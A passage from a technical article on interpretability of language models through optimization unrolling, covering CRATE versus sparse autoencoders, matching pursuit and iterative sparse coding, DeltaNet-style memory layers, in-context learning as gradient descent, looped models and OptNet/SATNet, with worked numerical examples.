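A sparse autoencoder offers similar readability without changing the language model. It is a small network trained after the language model to split its activations into a larger number of sparse features. Bai and Ma trained autoencoders on GPT-2 models with one to three layers and scored the features in the same way.

On the two OpenAI scores, CRATE's neurons beat the autoencoder features at two and three layers. At three layers, the neurons averaged 9.1 on the top-and-random score and the autoencoder features averaged 6.4. On the Anthropic score, the autoencoder features did better than the neurons of either model. Bai and Ma also trained autoencoders on CRATE, and the gains they report imply that the average Anthropic score rose to about 17 for both models. By this measure, CRATE's built-in sparsity gave no advantage once both models had an autoencoder.

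Bai and Ma argue that CRATE avoids the errors that autoencoders introduce. In the three-layer GPT-2, replacing one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the loss from 3.11 to between 3.29 and 3.39, depending on the layer. CRATE needs no such replacement, but its ordinary loss was 3.46. At this size, CRATE therefore predicts worse than GPT-2 does with one layer reconstructed. CRATE's higher loss is also always present, whereas GPT-2 needs the autoencoder only while someone is inspecting it.

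Steering a model means changing an activation to influence its output. Bai and Ma raised the activations of particular CRATE neurons, and in the examples they show, the words that became more likely matched the neurons' explanations. They point out that this involves no reconstruction error, but neither does changing a neuron in GPT-2, so the benefit depends on whether CRATE's neurons are easier to understand. CRATE does avoid the need to train autoencoders, which took between four hours and a day per layer on one processor.

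### The largest models so far

The largest derived language model is the Token Statistics Transformer, with 655 million parameters, and the largest CRATE-type vision network is a CRATE-α with 527 million. Standard vision transformers (ViTs) have reached 22 billion. After training on captioned images, the largest CRATE-α classified 72.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on ImageNet's labels, 2.5 points more than the next size down. A standard ViT of the same class did better, though its training was somewhat different.

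Work from 2026 has extended the derivations more than it has increased the size of the models. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* adds a derivation of a version of CRATE for text, in which each token can use only earlier tokens. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) derives language-model layers from an energy function, but tests them only at around a hundred million parameters and leaves larger models to future work.

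*Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the mismatch between CRATE's objective and its training loss. It moves the expansion term into the loss, which pushes the network's final representations to spread out evenly in all directions, and unrolls ADMM on the compression and sparsity terms. The resulting network has no separate feed-forward block, only attention, a ReLU and a running record of the disagreement between two copies of the tokens. It scored 88.88% on CIFAR-10 and 63.54% on CIFAR-100, against 89.18% and 63.56% for a CRATE with the same training, and used about 31% fewer parameters. However, the loss acts on the final representations, which may differ from the tokens inside the layers, so it doesn't directly enforce the expansion term where the derivation uses it. All the experiments ran on a single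 processor.

These models are much smaller than current language models. Llama 3.1 8B, on which researchers tested descent constraints, has twelve times as many parameters as the largest derived language model. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 1,500 times as many as that derived model. It uses only about 32 billion of them for each token.

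## Using unrolling to inspect language models and their reasoning

Derived transformers are far too small to replace current language models, but optimization steps also appear in the tools researchers use to inspect large models and in some of those models' layers.

### A sparse autoencoder as one step of sparse coding

A sparse autoencoder takes the activation vector x from one layer of a language model and describes it with a few columns of a learned dictionary D. Researchers hope that each column stands for something recognizable, such as a topic or a programming language. The encoder computes a code, and the decoder multiplies the code by D to reconstruct x. The basic encoder is

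z = ReLU( Wx + b )

This is nearly the same as the first step of ISTA. If the code starts at zero and negative coefficients are forbidden, that step is

z = ReLU( (1/L)Dᵀx − θ )

The two agree when W equals Dᵀ/L and every entry of b is −θ. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* derives this correspondence and treats the sparse autoencoder as single-layer LISTA. But Gregor and LeCun trained LISTA to match codes from a conventional solver, whereas a basic sparse autoencoder is trained to minimize the sparse-coding objective itself, so it needs no target codes.

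An inspector can read off the dictionary D, the code for any activation, and the part of the activation that the code doesn't reconstruct. But training doesn't tie the encoder weights W to D, so the encoder need not be an ISTA step on the dictionary being inspected. The encoder also takes only one step from a zero code, which never uses LISTA's mutual inhibition matrix S, so the coefficients of similar columns can't suppress each other.

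### What one step misses

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the sparse autoencoder as amortized inference, because it learns one function and applies it to every activation instead of solving a new optimization problem for each. The amortization gap is the difference in quality between that function's codes and the best available ones.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the amortisation gap can't be zero if the encoder has to recover every sparse code exactly and there are more features than dimensions. To see why, suppose there are three features in two dimensions, and at most two are active at once. Their directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, so they add up to zero.

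Suppose the encoder's weights are the features' own directions, with no threshold. It encodes each feature correctly when that feature is active alone. But when the first two are both active with strength 1, they partly cancel each other, and the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). An iterative method can compare the unexplained part of the signal with the three directions and add the result to the code. Repeating this step gives (0.75, 0.75, 0), then (0.875, 0.875, 0), and the error halves each time.

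Better weights can't solve the problem in one step. The first unit must output 1 when feature 1 is active, whether or not feature 2 is also active, so feature 2 must contribute zero to that unit. The same holds for feature 3. But feature 1's direction is minus the sum of the other two, so feature 1 would then contribute zero too.

The theorem covers every possible sparse code, including ones that may never occur in a language model. O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier results showed that one-step encoders recover typical codes with high probability. The argument does not apply to networks with several steps, such as LISTA.

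Their experiments with simulated data support the idea that better inference helps. The data had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 features active at a time. Sparse coding recovered codes whose correlation with the true codes was over 10% higher than that of the sparse autoencoder's codes.

The results on GPT-2 were less favourable to iteration. O'Neill and colleagues trained three encoders on 406 million tokens of text: an ordinary one, an iterative one with 100 steps, and one that had a hidden layer and was not derived from an algorithm. They scored the features much as Bai and Ma scored CRATE's neurons. GPT-4o wrote the explanations and predicted which examples would activate each feature. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.6 for the ordinary and iterative encoders and 0.83 for the one with a hidden layer. If half the examples activate a feature, predicting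 "active" every time scores 0.67, so 0.6 is a poor result.

The encoder with the least readable computation therefore produced the features that were easiest to explain. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they had not trained the iterative method well, and it reconstructed the activations less accurately than the other two. Still, the result shows that a more readable inspection tool does not always find more readable features.

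### Choosing one feature at a time

Matching pursuit is a different algorithm for sparse coding. At every step, it finds the dictionary column that best matches the unexplained part of the signal, adds that column to the code and subtracts its contribution. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) unrolls matching pursuit into a sparse autoencoder called MP-SAE.

For example, with the two-column dictionary from the first section, the signal (2.6, 0.8) is 2 times the first column plus 1 times the second.

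| Step | Column chosen | Code | Length of the unexplained part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | first | (2.6, 0) | 0.80 |
| 2 | second | (2.6, 0.64) | 0.48 |
| 3 | first | (2.216, 0.64) | 0.29 |

The first step attributes too much of the input to the column it chooses, and later steps correct this. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that the reconstruction error doesn't rise because each step removes the remainder's entire component along the chosen column. An inspector can therefore follow the choices in order and stop at any point, knowing that the reconstruction is no worse than before, though this isn't guaranteed for the individual coefficients.

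Costa and colleagues wanted MP-SAE to represent hierarchies, such as a general concept and its more specific versions. They tested it on 20 artificial concepts, 11 parents and 9 children. Two common kinds of sparse autoencoder merged the children with their parents. A third, designed for hierarchies, kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the sibling relations when siblings overlapped little or moderately, but not when they overlapped strongly. On four image models, it also reconstructed activations better than the alternatives with the same number of active features.

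In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) got a less encouraging result on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. MP-SAE again reconstructed activations better, but its features were worse for detecting concepts. They also showed more feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over its role. The hierarchical design should have reduced a similar problem. Training took about 24 hours, compared with about 2 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Chanin says the comparison isn't rigorous, but it is direct evidence about a language model, whereas the main results of Costa and colleagues come from artificial data and image models.

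Matching pursuit can also take little compute if the dictionary doesn't have to be trained by gradient descent. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) builds its dictionary from actual activations, adding those that the existing dictionary reconstructs worst. This takes about 1% of the time and data needed to train a sparse autoencoder, and the method has been run on Llama 3.1 405B with one consumer graphics processor. Its reconstructions are usually less accurate than a sparse autoencoder's, but every dictionary column is the model's activation on a particular piece of text and can be traced back to it.

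### More steps on a poor dictionary

Better inference can't find features that the dictionary doesn't contain. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated encoder errors from dictionary errors by keeping the dictionaries of trained sparse autoencoders and replacing their encoders with FISTA, the accelerated form of ISTA. On simulated data, this hardly improved the recovery of the true features, and many of the learned dictionary columns pointed in the wrong directions.

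The test used combinations of features absent from the training data, and a simple classifier trained on FISTA's codes had to detect whether one feature was strongly active. When FISTA was given the true dictionary, the classifier was about 97% accurate, even with 10,000 possible features. When FISTA had to learn the dictionary, the classifier reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a classifier applied directly to the activations. With thousands of features, dictionary learning failed for this method as well.

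On Gemma-2-2B, classifiers averaged 95.79% accuracy with iterative codes, 94.63% with codes from a sparse autoencoder and 95.62% with the raw activations. The iterative codes gave higher accuracy than the sparse autoencoder's codes on all eight datasets, but their average was only 0.17 percentage points above that of the raw activations. The datasets also don't test new combinations of concepts, where sparse autoencoders had failed in simulations.

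*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeFOND, a method that changes both inference and dictionary learning. BeFOND has no encoder. For each activation, it starts with a probability that each feature is present and updates these probabilities over several steps. A likely feature lowers the probability of others that overlap with it, much as learning that it rained makes a sprinkler a less likely cause of wet grass. LISTA's mutual inhibition matrix serves the same purpose.

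Ordinary gradient training also learns rare features slowly, because a column that is active in 1% of the examples contributes to only 1% of the gradient steps. BeFOND's learning rule rescales the updates to compensate. Under idealized conditions, rare and common features are then provably learned at the same rate.

The method was tested on Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of up to 524,288 columns. One test, RAVEL, measures whether changing a feature alters one attribute of something while leaving its other attributes alone. The other measures how well a single feature detects a concept.

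| Method, with the largest dictionary | RAVEL | Detection accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BeFOND | 0.827 | 78.9% |
| BatchTopK, a sparse autoencoder | 0.748 | below 77.4% |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK, a hierarchical version | below 0.748 | 77.4% |
| Another iterative method, with an ordinary learning rule | 0.685 | 75.1% |

The method in the last row also takes repeated inference steps, but it did worse than the one-step autoencoders, so iteration alone doesn't explain BeFOND's advantage. This fits the finding of Barin-Pacela and colleagues that the dictionary matters most. BeFOND needs more computation per activation, and the language-model tests cover one layer of one small model.

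All these methods make the tool's calculation easier to follow. They don't reveal the calculation that produced the activation, since the language model was never trained on the tool's objective. (The CRATE language model instead builds a sparse code into its own layers.)

### Memory layers as online optimization

Some language models contain layers whose updates really are optimization steps. DeltaNet, which Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber introduced in 2021, stores associations in a matrix M. Each token supplies a key k and a value v, and the memory should return v when multiplied by k. The recall error is

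½‖Mk − v‖²

Its gradient with respect to M is (Mk − v)kᵀ, so a gradient step of size β gives the DeltaNet update:

M ← M − β(Mk − v)kᵀ

If the key has length 1, the step multiplies the difference between the recalled and intended values by 1 − β. A later token can retrieve information by multiplying M by its own query vector. The updates are a form of online optimization, with one step per token on an objective that changes with every token. An unrolled imaging network instead takes many steps on the same measurements.

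Suppose the memory should return 3 for the key (1, 0) and 1 for the key (0.6, 0.8). The values are single numbers, so M is a row of two numbers, starting at (0, 0). With β = 1, the first step gives (3, 0). For the second key, this memory returns 1.8 instead of 1, so the next step subtracts 0.8 times the key from M and leaves (2.52, −0.64). The memory now returns exactly 1 for the second key, but it returns 2.52 instead of 3 for the first.

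| Method | Memory | Recall for first key (target 3) | Recall for second key (target 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear attention, which adds value times key | (3.6, 0.8) | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| DeltaNet | (2.52, −0.64) | 2.52 | 1 |
| Least squares on both pairs | (3, −1) | 3 | 1 |

MesaNet, which von Oswald and colleagues scaled to about a billion parameters in 2025, comes close to the last row. At every token, it uses an iterative solver called conjugate gradient to solve a least-squares recall problem over the sequence so far. The problem also penalizes large memories and gives older tokens less weight. MesaNet predicted text better than earlier recurrent models but needed more computation at each token.

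A layer that fully solves its least-squares problem may still recall the wrong value. If a key first comes with the value 3 and later with 5, DeltaNet with β = 1 returns 5, while equally weighted least squares returns 4. The newer value is right if the text has corrected a mistake, but the average may be better if both values are noisy. Someone inspecting the layer can state exactly which rule it applied, but needs to know the task to judge whether that rule was appropriate.

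Some large models released in 2025 use layers of this family. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, uses Gated DeltaNet, a version that can also fade old memories, in three of every four layers. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, with 48 billion parameters, uses a related layer in the same proportion. Their developers chose these layers largely to save memory and computation on long texts, since M stays the same size however long the text gets.

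For any token, an inspector can calculate what M would return for a chosen key, how large the recall error was and how much of it the update removed. But learned matrices produce the keys and values, and the inspector cannot tell from the recall objective what they represent. These models also keep some ordinary attention layers, which can access earlier tokens directly, so a fact missing from M may still be available to the model.

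### Gradient descent found in trained transformers

DeltaNet's designers built the gradient step into its architecture. Von Oswald and colleagues claimed in 2023 that training could instead lead an ordinary-looking transformer to carry out gradient descent on examples in its input. Adapting to such examples without changing the weights is called in-context learning.

The basic construction is simple. Let the examples be pairs xᵢ and yᵢ, and let the task be to predict y for a new input x. If a linear model starts with weights of zero and takes one gradient step of size η on the summed squared errors, its prediction is

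η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention head without softmax can compute the same sum, with each xᵢ as a key, yᵢ as its value and the new x as the query. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained such layers on regression problems and found that the trained layers closely matched gradient descent, in some cases even in their weights.

Matching outputs alone are weak evidence that a network follows a particular algorithm. Suppose the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the new input is 3 and the step size η is 0.2. The gradient step and exact least squares both predict 6. If we change the second example to 3 → 6, the gradient step predicts 12, while least squares still predicts 6. To tell which algorithm a network follows, researchers need many inputs on which the algorithms differ, or direct evidence from the weights.

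Later work raised two objections. Fu and colleagues found that transformers trained on linear regression improved from layer to layer less like gradient descent than like Newton's method, which uses curvature to converge faster. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi questioned whether the results extend to language models, which learn from ordinary text, because the original experiments trained networks specifically on regression examples, often with simplified attention. In their tests, including some on LLaMA 7B, in-context learning and gradient descent responded differently to the order of the examples and changed the model's predictions in different ways.

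In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the claim about trained transformers is specific, because it depends on the parameter values and can be false for a particular model. The claim that DeltaNet takes a gradient step is generic, because it holds for any keys, values and step sizes. The generic claim is therefore much more certain, but also much less informative about what a given model has learned.

### Repeating a block without an objective

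Looped language models resemble unrolled solvers because they apply the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Users can give a hard problem more passes without adding parameters. But the training loss usually depends only on the predicted text. There is no separate function that every pass should lower, so researchers can't calculate how far an intermediate state is from the answer.

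In 2025, Geiping and colleagues trained a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters. As they repeated the block, the internal states for some tokens settled down, while others moved in loops or kept drifting. Once a state has settled, further passes will hardly change the output, but this doesn't prove that the output is correct. For example, the update h ← 0.5h + 2 settles at 4 and h ← 0.5h + 3 settles at 6, but we can't tell from either number which problem the update was supposed to solve.

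Lu and colleagues then looked for readable reasoning in the same model. They gave it arithmetic problems, converted its intermediate states into words, and tracked when the intermediate and final results became likely. If the model worked through a problem step by step, the intermediate result should have become prominent before the final one. They found only limited evidence of this pattern. The readable content also changed sharply between layers of the repeated block and depended on the conversion method.

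This doesn't rule out step-by-step reasoning in a form that those methods miss. Converting states into words works best when the states resemble those that normally produce text, and the earlier passes don't have to produce such states. An inspector can use the dictionary to check ISTA's intermediate codes, but a looped model has no known equivalent of that dictionary.

### Layers that solve a stated problem

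An optimization layer goes to the other extreme. Its output is the solution of an explicit problem, and training adjusts the problem. OptNet, which Amos and Kolter introduced in 2017, solves

minimize ½zᵀQz + qᵀz, subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h

Training can fit the objective, the constraints or both by differentiating the conditions that hold at the solution, much as it does for equilibrium networks. Amos and Kolter trained such a layer to solve 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles from examples, without giving it the rules.

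A network can learn correct constraints that look different from the rules a person would write. Suppose a person would write z₁ + z₂ = 1 and z₃ + z₄ = 1. The network might instead learn z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ = 2 and z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄ = 0. These constraints give A different rows but allow exactly the same answers. An inspector should therefore compare the sets of allowed answers rather than the individual entries of A.

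SATNet, from 2019, learns logical constraints by solving a relaxed version of the problem of making as many logical clauses true as possible. It solved 98.3% of unseen 9-by-9 Sudoku puzzles. Its weights weren't readable as rules, but in 2023 Li and colleagues found a way to decode weights of this kind into logical formulas. They verified that the decoded Sudoku rules were equivalent to the real ones, and an exact solver using the decoded rules solved every test puzzle.

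This is the section's strongest example of recovering what a network has learned, since researchers could state the rules, prove them correct and use them without the network. Sudoku makes all three unusually easy because its rules are known, complete and written in symbols that the layer receives directly. Chang and colleagues showed in 2020 that SATNet's apparent success on pictures of digits had depended on labels for the individual digits leaking into training, and that it failed completely without them. Readable constraints are of little use if the network hasn't learned what the symbols refer to.

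### From a known update rule to readable reasoning

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, a well-understood method, to look for "reasoning features" in a language model by choosing features that are much more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features respond to reasoning or to words that often accompany it, such as "wait" and "therefore".

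Their theory shows how the sparse-coding objective can favour words over reasoning. Suppose an activation contains a cue of size 1 along one dictionary column, and reasoning that also has a total size of 1 but is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular columns, so each has a coefficient of only 0.1. Soft-thresholding by 0.15 leaves 0.85 of the cue and removes the reasoning entirely. If the reasoning were spread over four columns, each coefficient would be 0.5 and would survive.

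The example assumes a perfect dictionary and an exact solution. More ISTA steps or a better encoder would not help, because the information is missing even from the exact minimizer of the objective.

Ma and colleagues examined 100 candidate features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. They inserted a few words or short phrases associated with a feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination. For features that the insertions did not activate, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them, and reworded real reasoning so that it no longer did. No feature that they analysed met all their criteria for tracking reasoning.

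The criteria are strict, since a feature has to respond to reasoning however it is worded. The experiments test features one at a time, so a group of features could still carry the information. Reasoning in the input also isn't quite the same as reasoning by the model. But the results are a serious problem for anyone who labels a single feature "reasoning" because it is active on worked solutions.

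Knowing the update rule doesn't fill this gap in the other cases either. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* showed with RoBERTa that descent constraints can make a language model's loss fall more steadily from layer to layer, but a falling loss doesn't identify the steps of an argument. DeltaNet's rule explains how a value entered the memory, but not why the model wrote it there or whether the answer depends on it.

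An engineer could test whether a model's answer depends on a value stored in its memory by changing that value and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. Suppose a DeltaNet layer appears to store 7 as the result of the first step in an arithmetic problem, and the next step is to add 5. If the engineer replaces the 7 with 9, the answer should change from 12 to 14. If it stays at 12, the stored value did not determine the answer, and the model may have used an attention layer or recalculated the result.
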